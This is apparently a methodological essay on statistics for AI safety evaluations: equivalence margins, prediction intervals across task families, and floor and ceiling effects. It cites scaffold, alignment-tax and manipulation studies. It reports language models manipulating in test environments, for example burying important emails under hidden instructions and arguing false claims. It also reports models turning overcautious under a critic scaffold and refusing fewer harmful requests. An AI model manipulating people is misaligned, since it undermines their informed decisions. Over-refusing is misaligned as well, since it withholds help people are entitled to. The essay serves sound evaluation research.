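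In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about experiments on language. Researchers would test a few dozen words and analyse the results as if those were the only words of interest, then draw conclusions about the whole language. Tal Yarkoni has since extended the argument to tasks, stimuli and other features of an experiment that researchers hold fixed while making general claims. An AI evaluator who collects thousands of responses across eight task families still has a sample of only eight families, and more responses cannot make up for that when the claim is about families in general.

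For a single new family, Higgins and colleagues propose this prediction interval:

*d̄* ± *t*_(*k*−2) × √[τ² + SE(*d̄*)²].

With 6 degrees of freedom, the multiplier for 95% is 2.45, so the interval is 1.0 ± 2.45 × √(4.32 + 0.82) = 1.0 ± 5.5, or about −4.5 to +6.5. The first term under the root is the variation between families, and the second is the uncertainty about their mean. The developer can't promise that a ninth family would stay even within the ordinary 5-point margin. Adding families would narrow the interval, but even with a very large number it would still extend about two τ either side of the mean.

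In the eating-disorder studies, the interval for the mean effect runs from 0.19 to 0.53, while the prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.01 to 0.74. The average effect is clearly above zero, but the true effect in the next study might be zero.

The formula makes strong assumptions. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the *k* − 2 degrees of freedom as an ad hoc modification and notes that the interval assumes normally distributed true effects. A set of eight contrasts, with seven near zero and one at 7, doesn't look much like a normal distribution. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises researchers to read these intervals cautiously even when their average coverage is about right.

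A more serious assumption is that the families are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data the evaluator had no reason to expect a larger contrast in one than in another. A safety-critical family may well violate this. If the developer sets family 8 aside as a different kind of task, the other seven have a mean of 0.14, show no variation beyond sampling error, and give a prediction interval of about −1.3 to +1.6. Which interval is right depends on whether the next family will resemble family 8 or the other seven, and that can't be determined from the eight contrasts. Higgins and colleagues also stress that nobody really draws studies at random from a population. Evaluators don't draw task families at random either, but choose them because someone thought of them or had the data.

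The same assumption affects estimates for individual families. Random-effects methods often "borrow strength" by pulling each estimate towards the mean. With τ² = 4.32, they would move family 8 from +7 to 2.25/6.57 × 1 + 4.32/6.57 × 7 = 4.9. This is sensible if family 8 is one of a batch of similar tasks and happened to come out high. If it is a different kind of task, the adjustment uses harmless results from other families to make a dangerous result look smaller. Even the adjusted figure is well above 2 here.

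### The price of strictness

A strict rule can fail a claim that is true. Lakens gives a formula for the number of observations per condition that an equivalence test needs when the true contrast is zero. For a yes-or-no outcome with base rate *p*, it becomes

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*_α + *z*_β/2)² / *m*²,

where *z*_α is 1.645 for tests at 5%, and *z*_β/2 is 1.28 for 80% *power*, the probability of passing when the claim is true. With a base rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 2 × 0.09 × 8.56/0.0004, or about 3,900 independent responses with the scaffold and as many without it. The standard error of 1.5 in the example corresponds to only 800. A 5-point margin needs about 620, because the required number falls with the square of the margin.

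The calculation assumes a true contrast of exactly zero. If the scaffold raised the true rate by 1 point, which the margin allows, the test would pass only 43% of the time with the same 3,900 responses. The calculation also assumes independent responses. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 3,900 responses to 50 prompts carry less information than 3,900 independent ones. Running the same prompts in both conditions can reduce the data needed. If a prompt's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,930 prompts with one response per condition would be enough. The formula also gives a smaller sample size as *p* approaches zero, but this reduction is misleading if the scores are stuck at the bottom of the scale.

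Each test needs more responses as the number of families grows. If each of eight independent tests has 80% power, they all pass with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.17. A developer with a harmless scaffold would then fail to show that it is harmless five times out of six. For an 80% chance of passing all eight, each test needs 0.8^(1/8) = 97.2% power, which takes about 1,070 responses per condition for each ordinary family and 6,700 for the safety-critical one.

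The example falls well short of this. With 800 responses per condition, each ordinary family has a 91% chance of passing if its true contrast is zero, and the chance that all seven pass is only 51%. The eighth can't pass. The experiment could therefore justify rejecting the claim, but it could never have supported it.

Lakens observes that with narrow equivalence bounds, only a meta-analysis will usually have enough power, and he gives an equivalence test for the pooled effect. That test can support a claim about the average but not one about every family, which is harder to establish. An evaluator who lacks the resources to test every family can still make an honest claim about fewer families or with wider margins, provided they choose the families and margins before seeing the data.

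### What a finite set of tests can certify

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator has tested each family on the list. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when tests on part of a collection can support a guarantee about all of it. In their setup, the evaluator can send items to a model and see a score for each response but can't inspect the model, which stays fixed throughout. An *environment* is a probability distribution over test items, so it plays the part of a task family here. The goal is to estimate the model's average loss in all *m* environments at once, with every error below ε, and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. (For a contrast between two conditions, the errors could add up to 2ε.)

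Without further assumptions, the number of tests needed grows with the number of environments. Wu and colleagues construct *m* environments that contain one item each, and a model whose failure rate on each item is independently a little above or a little below one half, so results on one item give no information about the others. If the evaluator runs *n* tests in total, some environment receives no more than *n*/*m* of them on average, and telling the two rates apart takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε². The total must therefore grow at least as fast as *m*/ε². Estimating only the worst environment's loss doesn't reduce this total, because any environment might be the worst.

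The position improves if the environments share items. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap by looking for one distribution *q* from which to draw test items for every environment. For an environment *p*, the mismatch is

χ²(*p*‖*q*) = Σ (*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*) − 1)² *q*(*z*),

summed over items *z*. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if *p* favours items that *q* seldom produces. The *χ²-radius*, *V*, is the mismatch of the worst-served environment under the best possible *q*. The evaluator draws items from *q*, and to estimate the loss in environment *p* multiplies each score by *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*), so that items common in *p* count for more. Averaging these weighted scores in blocks and taking the median of the block averages protects the estimate against a few huge weights. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed is at most of the order

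(1 + *V*) log(*m*/δ)/ε².

The number of environments now enters the bound only through a logarithm. If each environment is a uniform distribution over half of a common pool of items, *V* is at most 1. With δ at 5%, going from 8 such environments to 1,000 roughly doubles the bound, whereas the requirement for environments with nothing in common would rise at least 125-fold.

They also show that this is close to the best possible. Some dependence on log *m* is unavoidable even when *V* is small. Methods that draw from a single *q* need at least on the order of *V*/ε² tests, provided that no environment puts far more weight than *q* on very rare items. Whether this holds without that condition is an open question. The upper bound also extends to infinitely many environments if a finite set of them approximates all the rest closely enough.

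The positive results require the evaluator to know every environment's distribution, because the weights *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*) can't be computed otherwise. This is realistic for some problems, such as estimating how a model would do on the same questions in a different mix of topics, but much less so for stability claims across different kinds of task. Nobody can write down the probability of a given sales dialogue, and sales dialogues share hardly any items with bias questions, so such families are close to the case with no shortcut. The model must also stay fixed during testing, but Wu and Xiao saw a change within days under one model name.

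Wu and colleagues' impossibility result is about a stronger type of claim, that a model makes no errors, or at most a certain number, over an entire set of inputs. They study Boolean circuits, which are simple networks of logic gates that take *n* bits and return a 1 or a 0. Here a 1 stands for a failure. The evaluator wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within *M*. For large enough *n*, and circuits whose permitted size is at least a constant times *n*, no method using *T* tests can do this for every circuit with probability 2/3 or more if

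*T*(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*n*−2).

The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails only on a run of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. Under the inequality, *T* tests hit the failing run with probability at most 1/4, so at least three quarters of the time the evaluator sees no failures from either circuit. No estimate is within *M* of both 0 and 2*M* + 1, so the evaluator's estimate must then be wrong for one of the circuits. If each circuit is equally likely, the evaluator is wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time, more than the permitted third. With 40-bit inputs and a tolerance of 1,000 failures, the inequality holds for up to 137 million tests.

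This is consistent with the results for average loss, because two thousand failures among the trillion possible 40-bit inputs hardly change the average. An evaluator could estimate the failure rate very accurately and still miss every failure. In AI evaluation, random sampling can support the claim that a scaffold raises the unsafe-response rate in a family by less than 2 points, but it can only refute, not establish, the claim that the scaffold never causes an unsafe response there.

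The theorem covers circuits, and Wu and colleagues only expect something similar to hold for neural networks. They also give an exception. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model computes a *parity function*, which reports whether the number of 1s in some chosen set of input positions is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss a wrong one less than once in a million times. A few tests are enough because the evaluator already knows that a wrong model fails often. For a language model, the evaluator would need an independent reason to believe that failures in an untested family would also show up in the tested ones.

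## Experiments reported family by family: exceedances in safety-critical tasks

The developer's eight families are invented, but the same pattern appears in tests of real scaffolds. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same safety questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Two of the scaffolds changed the rate of safe responses by less than 1 point when all the questions were pooled, but the results for each kind of question look very different.

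### A small average over large differences

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. In the ReAct scaffold, a model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the draft answer, which the first call may then revise. The map-reduce scaffold breaks the question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls and combines the results in a final call.

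The questions came from four benchmarks (fixed sets of test items), which can serve as task families:

- BBQ: 800 questions that tempt a model to rely on a social stereotype.
- TruthfulQA: 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs.
- A sycophancy set: 500 questions on which the user has already voiced an opinion, where the safe answer resists the pressure to agree.
- XSTest/OR-Bench: 125 harmful requests that the model should refuse and 375 that only look harmful, which it should answer.

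Gringras registered a margin of 2 points before collecting the data. The scores count safe responses, so a negative contrast means the scaffold made the models less safe.

| Change in safe responses (points) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | near 0 (equivalent) | −7.6 | about −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.9 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.4 |
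| XSTest/OR-Bench | about −5 | near 0 (equivalent) | +8.4 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 (equivalent) | −0.8 (equivalent) | −7.3 |

The −7.6 and the approximate entries are calculated from other figures in the paper. In the pooled results, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both pass the equivalence test, with 90% intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3. Both effects are statistically significant, so they are probably real but too small to matter by the registered standard. However, only 4 of the 12 single-benchmark contrasts pass the test, and no scaffold passes it on all four benchmarks.

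The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is small because its effects cancel out. BBQ supplies nearly a third of the responses, so its 7.6-point fall lowers the pooled rate by about 2.4 points. Gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy add back about 1.3 and 0.3 points, leaving a total of about −0.8. The fall on BBQ is too large to be sampling error. Even if the six models' answers to a question carried no more information than one model's, the 95% interval would run from about −10.9 to −4.3, entirely beyond the margin.

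It is less clear whether this fall is a safety problem. In half the BBQ questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is to say so. With the critic, accuracy on these rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. In the other half, the passage contains the answer, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ questions, Gringras told the models to review their answers aggressively for bias. The share of "unknown" responses to questions whose answer was in the passage rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The critic seems mostly to make the models overcautious rather than biased.

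The verdict depends on how the evaluator defined the family. The multi-agent scaffold has a confirmed exceedance if the safety-critical family is all of BBQ, but it slightly improves safety if the family is only the questions where a model might fill a gap with a stereotype. The narrower definition is closer to the harm. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek fails on that definition too, because its rate of biased choices where the passage gave no answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

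An average over models can hide as much as an average over benchmarks. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only +0.4 points, which is not significant but doesn't pass the equivalence test either. The same 500 questions gave these results for the five models with usable data:

| Answers that resist the user's opinion (%) | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
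| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

With about 500 answers per cell, the 95% intervals are roughly −23 to −11 for Opus and +14 to +24 for Llama 4. The Gail–Simon test detected no reversal in the developer's data but detects a clear one here, with a statistic of about 32 against a critical value of 6.5 for five groups. The pooled figure would badly mislead a developer deciding whether to put Opus into this scaffold.

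Under map-reduce, four of the five models end up between 29.8% and 33.4%, although they started between 11.0% and 49.0%. The scaffold seems to replace much of each model's own behaviour with behaviour common to all of them, which lowers good scores and raises poor ones. This pattern describes only five models, and part of it may come from the questions, since map-reduce hides the answer options from most of the worker calls.

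Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single composite safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so four benchmarks are too few to show whether such a score is useless or very good. Gringras concludes that developers should not base deployment decisions on a single composite score.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which weakens the study's comparisons between models. Without Opus, the pooled map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains highly significant, and the differences between benchmarks remain. The finding that Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions can't be tested without Opus, so it needs replication with software built another way.

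### When the general claim fails

An evaluator can decide in advance what to conclude if only some families pass. Yuan (2026) did this in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a study of the capability a model loses when a developer trains it to behave in a preferred way (the "alignment tax"). Yuan used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Yuan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, eight times from the same starting point, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in training).

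The two conditions here are the model before and after this training. Yuan compared them on three tasks about company filings, with 160 items each. The *extraction* task is to pull a company's stock symbol, a section name and a date from a passage. The *json* task is to write a correctly formatted request to a software tool, and the *router* task is to assign a query to one of five categories.

The plan set a margin of 5 points and three conditions for each task. The 90% intervals over the eight training runs and over the items both had to lie inside the margin, and at least seven of the eight runs had to be within 5 points individually. If every task passed, Yuan would make the general claim that training leaves accuracy within 5 points on all three tasks. If any failed, the plan required a separate conclusion for each task.

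| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | 90% interval, runs | 90% interval, items | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| Json | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Router | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

The router task alone is enough to reject the general claim, since even its best run lost almost 17 points. The average over the three tasks, −11.4, is also outside the margin, but only because there were so few tasks. If router had been one of twelve tasks and the other eleven had matched extraction, the mean would have been −3.0, which is inside the margin.

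Json failed the registered rule, but the result is inconclusive and not an exceedance, because its interval over items reaches just beyond the margin. Yuan counts both json and router as falsifying the general claim, but strictly, json only prevents the claim from being established.

The two json intervals differ because the interval over runs describes how the result would vary if Yuan retrained the model and tested it on the same 160 items, while the interval over items describes how it would vary with other items of the same kind. Across the eight runs, the model lost 45 previously correct answers and gained none. Five items account for 28 of those losses. Without these five, the fall would be about 1.4 points instead of 3.5. More training runs can't show whether such items are common in json tasks, since every run uses the same test items. A claim about the task family therefore needs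 the interval over items.

After the rule rejected the general claim, three narrower ones remained: training preserved extraction, did not demonstrably preserve json, and severely damaged router. Claims narrowed in this way would normally need new data, but Yuan's are better supported because Yuan had planned a separate test for each task and committed to reporting all of them. The extraction claim is slightly less secure than if extraction had been the only task tested, since three tasks give three chances of a false pass, but extraction passes by such a wide margin that this hardly matters.

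The explanation for the pattern is much less certain. Most of the training pairs contrasted long analytical answers with shorter, vaguer ones. Performance suffered most on Router, which requires a bare label, and Yuan suggests that performance suffers more the further a task's format is from the style of the training pairs. Yuan acknowledges that, with three tasks, other explanations fit equally well. Extraction also shares companies and document sections with the training data, which may have protected it.

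The registration calls for some caution because Yuan had seen two of the eight runs as pilots before freezing the plan, and no outside party confirmed the plan's dates, which come from Yuan's own records. The verdicts are the same for the other six runs. The tasks test capabilities, and Yuan did not study refusals or any other safety behaviour, so the case shows how an all-must-pass rule works but gives no evidence that this training makes a model unsafe.

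### Testing the narrower claim on a new family

A pattern that someone finds in a few families, like Yuan's suggestion about format, becomes more convincing if it predicts the result in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, took this step. They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine someone's informed decision, and they measured it in six models over 13,590 scenarios. They began with five environments:

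- *Bargaining*: two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state, so overstating pays.
- *Village Commons*: six agents contribute to a shared fund, and the model can take its share of the fund while contributing little.
- *Debate*: the model argues for a false statement before a panel of jurors, who are also models.
- *Sales*: it answers a buyer's questions about a product that may have defects.
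- *Committee*: it rates four candidates and has a private connection to one of them.

In every environment, they varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the incentive to succeed, and the difficulty (how much success depended on manipulation).

In Zaman and colleagues' experiments, the model that manipulated most in Debate manipulated least in Sales, so a test in one environment may not identify the most manipulative model in another. They ranked the six models in each environment under the instructions that permitted manipulation, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, and four pairs were negative.

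With only six models, each of these correlations is very imprecise. One would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and the highest was 0.55. The average is more informative. If the rankings were unrelated, the mean of ten such correlations would usually fall within about 0.28 of zero, as this one does. There could still be a weak general tendency, particularly because some models scored at the top or bottom of the scale, which makes them hard to rank. But the results do not support the claim that the models rank in the same order in every task family.

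The factors that made the models manipulate also differed between environments. The next table shows how strongly the models responded to each factor, averaged over the six models and ignoring direction. Each environment uses a different scale, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Environment | Instructions | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.112 | **0.250** | 0.034 |
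| Village Commons | **0.168** | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Debate | 0.007 | 0.014 | **0.056** |
| Sales | 0.026 | 0.010 | **0.087** |
| Committee | 0.327 | 0.181 | **0.603** |
| Inbox Triage (added later) | **0.104** | 0.079 | 0.017 |

No single factor dominates everywhere, so a general claim such as "instructions are the main driver of manipulation" fails. Zaman and colleagues replaced it with the narrower claim that instructions and incentives matter most for *commissive* manipulation, while difficulty matters most for *assertive* manipulation. Manipulation is commissive when a model misrepresents what it will do or takes a manipulative action, and assertive when it misrepresents facts. They classify Bargaining and Village Commons as commissive.

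Since they had derived this division from the first five environments, they couldn't also use those to test it. So they designed a sixth, Inbox Triage, and registered their predictions before running it. The model sorts 20 emails for a product manager. Its hidden instructions say that messages about a certain topic, such as complaints about billing, will count against its performance. They measured how much more often the model buries important messages on this topic than other messages.

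Zaman and colleagues classified this as commissive manipulation. They predicted that the response to instructions would be at least twice the response to difficulty on average, and larger in at least four of the six models. It was 6.1 times as large on average, and larger in five of the six. They also correctly predicted that instructions would be the strongest factor and that the incentive, which was only a sentence in the prompt, would produce an average response below 0.10.

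This is better evidence than another pattern in the original five environments would have been, but it supports only the commissive half of the claim, because there was no new environment for the assertive half. When each model was analysed separately in each environment, difficulty was the strongest factor in 17 of 18 assertive cases and none of 18 commissive ones. But these 36 cases come from only six environments, and a test that accounts for this gives a *p*-value of 0.106 for the difference between the groups, which would not normally count as significant.

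The prediction about incentives also shows how an average can hide exceptions. In Inbox Triage, the mean response was 0.079, below the threshold of 0.10, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.203 and Grok 4's was 0.187. The other four models were all below 0.05. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive has little effect if it is merely stated in the prompt, which is true of the average but wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.

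The sixth environment also had a more serious failure, unrelated to which factor is strongest. The researchers had predicted that models would bury at most 5% of important messages when explicitly instructed never to let the topic affect how they handled them. Llama 3.3 70B still buried 19.8%. The narrower claim about causes therefore passed its test in the same environment where a model failed a requirement that matters more for safety. Reporting only that the registered predictions about the pattern held would omit this failure.

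### Improvements that hide a loss

The averages so far were close to zero or negative. An average improvement is perhaps more dangerous, because people have less reason to check the results for each task family. In *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, Pan and Chen (2026) introduce SciValidityBench, 64 tasks that test whether a model knows what a piece of scientific evidence may be used for. For example, a result can support a firm conclusion if the researcher chose the analysis beforehand, but not if they picked it after seeing twenty results.

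Pan and Chen compared two ways of presenting an experiment's history to a model. One listed the events and connected them by order and by the objects involved. The other also stated the events' consequences, such as whether someone saw an outcome before fixing the plan. The second version raised the rate of valid decisions by 18.8, 18.3, 11.3 and 9.2 points in four models, and all four 95% intervals were above zero.

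Pan and Chen state that the effect is not a uniform improvement across the benchmark. In tasks about who saw which results and when, the gains ranged from 21.3 to 52.5 points. In tasks about sunk costs, where past spending should not influence a decision about the future, two models didn't improve and the other two got worse. A shared-sign claim would therefore be doubtful, even though the average claim is well supported for every model.

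Evaluators often check such an average by leaving out one family at a time and seeing whether the result stays positive. This guards against a single extreme family, but it can't show that the effect is general. In another comparison, Pan and Chen grouped tasks into 12 design families. Gemma-3-12B's average gain was 13.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.0 to 27.3. This interval implies that the gains have a standard deviation of about 24 points across families, nearly twice their mean.

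Suppose three of the 12 families gained 53 points each and the other nine gained nothing. The average would be 13.3, and the interval would be about 0 to 26, almost the same as the real one. Leaving out any single family would still give an average of at least 9.6, even though three quarters of the families showed no effect. To detect this, the evaluator needs to look at the 12 individual results, or at least count how many have intervals entirely above zero.

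A single benchmark can also hide a loss when its score combines two kinds of behaviour. XSTest/OR-Bench rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and it has three times as many harmless requests. Under map-reduce, the pooled score rose by 8.4 points, but Gringras reports that Llama 4's rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Llama 4's other figures imply that its overall score on the benchmark still rose by about 9 points, because it became much more willing to answer harmless requests.

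A developer worried mainly about unhelpful refusals might accept this trade-off, but the score would be a poor basis for claiming that the scaffold made Llama 4 safer. If refusing harmful requests is the safety-critical behaviour, the 125 harmful requests should be a separate family.

### No offsetting in safety-critical families

These cases suggest a rule in three parts:

1. Before the runs, the evaluator names the safety-critical families and gives each its own margin, tighter than the margin for ordinary families.
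2. The stability claim needs a pass in every one of them separately.
3. A confirmed exceedance in any of them rejects the claim, whatever happened in the other families.

Yuan's registered plan is a close precedent for the second and third points, although it used the same margin for every task and none of its tasks was safety-critical. Under the rule, the 7-point rise in family 8 is enough to decide the developer's case.

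The main reason for the rule is that the harms are different. If a scaffold makes a model less sycophantic but more willing to help with an attack, the people who benefit from the first change are not the ones who suffer from the second. Averaging the two changes gives each a weight, usually without anyone stating it. In Gringras's pooled figure, the weights are just the number of questions in each benchmark. Pooling all the manipulation scenarios would create the same problem, since Bargaining supplies 5,400 of the 13,590 and Village Commons 540, a ratio that reflects the experiment's design rather than the importance of the behaviour.

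Misuse is another reason to report results for each task family. Ordinary users bring a mix of tasks, so an average weighted by use gives some indication of their typical experience. Someone who wants harmful help looks for the kind of request where the model is weakest and can then send that kind every time, so the worst family is a better guide to the risk of misuse than the average.

The rule applies to the claim that safety holds in every family. That claim is false for a scaffold that prevents a hundred harmful responses in ordinary families but causes one in a critical family. Rejecting it may seem too strict, and there may well be cases where the developer should accept that trade. The developer can still use the scaffold and say openly that it makes one critical family worse and several others better. If a small deterioration is acceptable, the margin should allow for it.

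In a safety-critical family, usually only a change for the worse matters, so the evaluator can satisfy the rule with fewer responses by testing one side of the margin instead of both. With a base rate of 10% and a 2-point margin, the one-sided test requires about 2,800 responses per condition for an 80% chance of passing when the true contrast is zero, compared with 3,900 for the two-sided test. The evaluator can then claim only that the scaffold does not make this family meaningfully worse, which is slightly weaker than claiming that it makes no meaningful difference.

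The harder objection is that anyone who examines enough families will eventually find an exceedance by chance. Gringras's design contains 69 contrasts between a scaffold and direct calls, counting each model on each benchmark separately. If every true contrast lay exactly at its margin, tests at the 5% level would be expected to produce three or four false alarms. A critic of a scaffold could pick the worst contrast and call it safety-critical afterwards, which would be the same mistake as a developer picking the best one.

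Llama 4's refusal rate fell by 11.2 points on 125 harmful requests, with a standard error of about 3.9 if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The fall exceeds a 2-point margin by 2.3 standard errors, which would be enough to reject the claim if the evaluator had named this family in advance. But Gringras reports it as an example from six models and three scaffolds, and correcting for 18 comparisons would raise the threshold to about 2.8 standard errors. The result is therefore a good reason to suspect a problem, but it doesn't yet confirm an exceedance.

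The solution is to keep the list of critical families short, write it down before the runs, and retest any exceedance on new data. When the true contrast is exactly at the margin, two independent tests at the 5% level both give a false alarm once in 400 times. With three critical families, the chance of a double false alarm in any of them is therefore below 1%. A serious problem will usually show up again in the retest. If Llama 4's refusal rate really falls by 11.2 points, a run with 250 new harmful requests would detect an exceedance of the 2-point margin about 95% of the time. A retest of family 8 would detect an exceedance about as often if the true contrast is 7 points and the developer collects 800 new responses per condition, as many as in the original run.

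The confirmation run should use new items from the same family. In Yuan's json results, the same few items failed repeatedly across training runs, so rerunning them would mostly have confirmed that those items were difficult. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what happens if the second run doesn't confirm the first. A real but moderate exceedance can easily fail to reach significance the second time, so the cautious choice is to call the family inconclusive and withhold the general claim unless the combined data pass the test for being inside the margin.

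A developer can use a short list to leave out the families where they expect trouble. The list should therefore be based on how the model could cause serious harm in its intended use, and people other than the developer should be able to challenge the list before the runs. If an unlisted family produces an alarming result, as Llama 4's refusals did, the evaluator should report it as unconfirmed and add the family to the list for the next run.

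Gringras deliberately left out the most dangerous families, such as weapons and cyberattacks, partly because testing scaffolds on them could reveal new ways to misuse a model. We therefore don't know whether averages hide failures in those families as often as they do for bias and sycophancy, which is a reason to test them separately rather than assume they follow the average.

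## Measurements at the bottom and top of the scale

An evaluation can include a safety-critical task family without adequately testing whether the scaffold changes the model's behaviour there. Suppose the prompts in one of the developer's families are so blatantly harmful that the model refuses all 800, both with and without the scaffold. The contrast is then exactly zero. But the model might have refused these prompts even if the scaffold had badly weakened its judgement, and subtler requests of the same kind might have revealed that weakening.

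A *floor effect* occurs when scores are so close to the lowest possible value that they can't show a difference between conditions. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the highest possible value. For example, an unsafe-response rate of 0% can't fall, so a scaffold that makes the model safer looks like one that makes no difference. It can rise, but even a scaffold that makes the model substantially less safe can leave the rate at 0% if no prompt was close to eliciting an unsafe response.

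The 800 refusals put the true unsafe rate on prompts like these below 0.4% in each condition, so the developer may claim that the scaffold adds less than 5 percentage points on such prompts. Most readers would take this to mean that the scaffold leaves the model's safeguards intact for this kind of request, which the refusals don't show. Unless the claim is limited to prompts this easy, the task family is untested.

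### The same effect on two scales

*Odds* are useful for describing the problem. They are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose a scaffold doubles the odds of an unsafe response in every family.

| Rate before (%) | Rate after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 10 | 18.2 | +8.2 |
| 50 | 66.7 | +16.7 |
| 90 | 94.7 | +4.7 |
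| 99 | 99.5 | +0.5 |

Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds in every row, but the largest change in percentage points is more than 30 times the smallest. With a 5-point margin, only two of the five families contradict the claim, the ones that start at 10% and 50%.

Families near either end of the scale can therefore make a stable effect look unstable. Suppose four families start at 1% and four at 50%, with 800 responses per condition. Even with no sampling error, Cochran's *Q* would be about 157 in percentage points, against a critical value of 14.1, but zero in log-odds. An evaluator who looked only at percentage points would conclude that the effect depends on the kind of task, when it may depend only on each family's starting rate.

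The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made a general version of this argument in 1978. Memory researchers often found that a treatment had a larger effect in one condition than in another (an *interaction*), and drew conclusions about how memory works. Loftus pointed out that equal increases in the underlying strength of memory need not produce equal increases in the percentage of words people recall. If researchers know only that the two rise together, they may rescale the scores in any way that preserves their order, and some interactions disappear when they do.

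Other differences between families survive any rescaling. When two families move in the same direction, rescaling can remove a difference in size only if the family that starts higher also ends higher. If one family goes from 40% to 60% and another from 45% to 50%, the first has moved further on every scale, because its range contains the other's. A reversal of sign also survives, as when Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic and Llama 4 less under Gringras's map-reduce scaffold. Loftus's objection therefore applies to margin claims but not to shared-sign claims.

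Percentage points are usually the right scale for a safety margin because they reflect the number of harmful responses. Going from 1% to 2% adds 10,000 unsafe responses per million, while going from 50% to 67% adds about 170,000. Log-odds are better for judging whether a scaffold acts the same way across families, or for predicting its effect in a family with a different baseline. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so analysts usually add a small constant to the counts, and the result then depends on the constant.

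Either points or log-odds can be a reasonable scale, but the evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the data. Otherwise, in the example with four families at each level, they could choose log-odds to report stability or points to report instability.

### Zero failures and perfect scores

The usual standard error for a rate *p* from *n* responses is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. The *Wald interval* uses the observed rate as *p* and extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of that rate. If the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the standard error and the width of the interval are both zero for any *n*, so five passes out of five look as certain as 5,000 out of 5,000.

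When there are zero failures, a better upper limit is the highest true failure rate that could plausibly have produced that result. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. For example, zero failures in 60 runs are still consistent with a true rate of 4.9%.

The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works for any count. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the possible rate. For a perfect score on *n* items, the lower limit is *n*/(*n* + 1.96²). Fifty passes out of 50 give 50/53.84, or 92.9%. Two models with perfect scores on 50 items could therefore have true pass rates that differ by several percentage points.

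### An equivalence test that broke at the ceiling

Kadadekar (2026) ran into this problem in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by letting a small draft model propose the next few tokens (words or parts of words) for the main model to check. Kadadekar asked whether an unsafe draft model could affect the safety of the final answer. All runs used temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token.

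The core study compared three main models with and without a draft on 953 prompts, of which 468 tested safety and 485 were exam questions. Kadadekar reports 27 equivalence tests with a 3-point margin, and 25 passed. In the other two, on the exam benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge, both conditions scored 100%. The Wald standard error was therefore zero, and the equivalence test divides by it. A program that does the division gets no valid answer, while one that checks whether the 90% interval fits inside the margin reports a pass, because the interval runs from 0 to 0. Both results would be the same for any number of questions.

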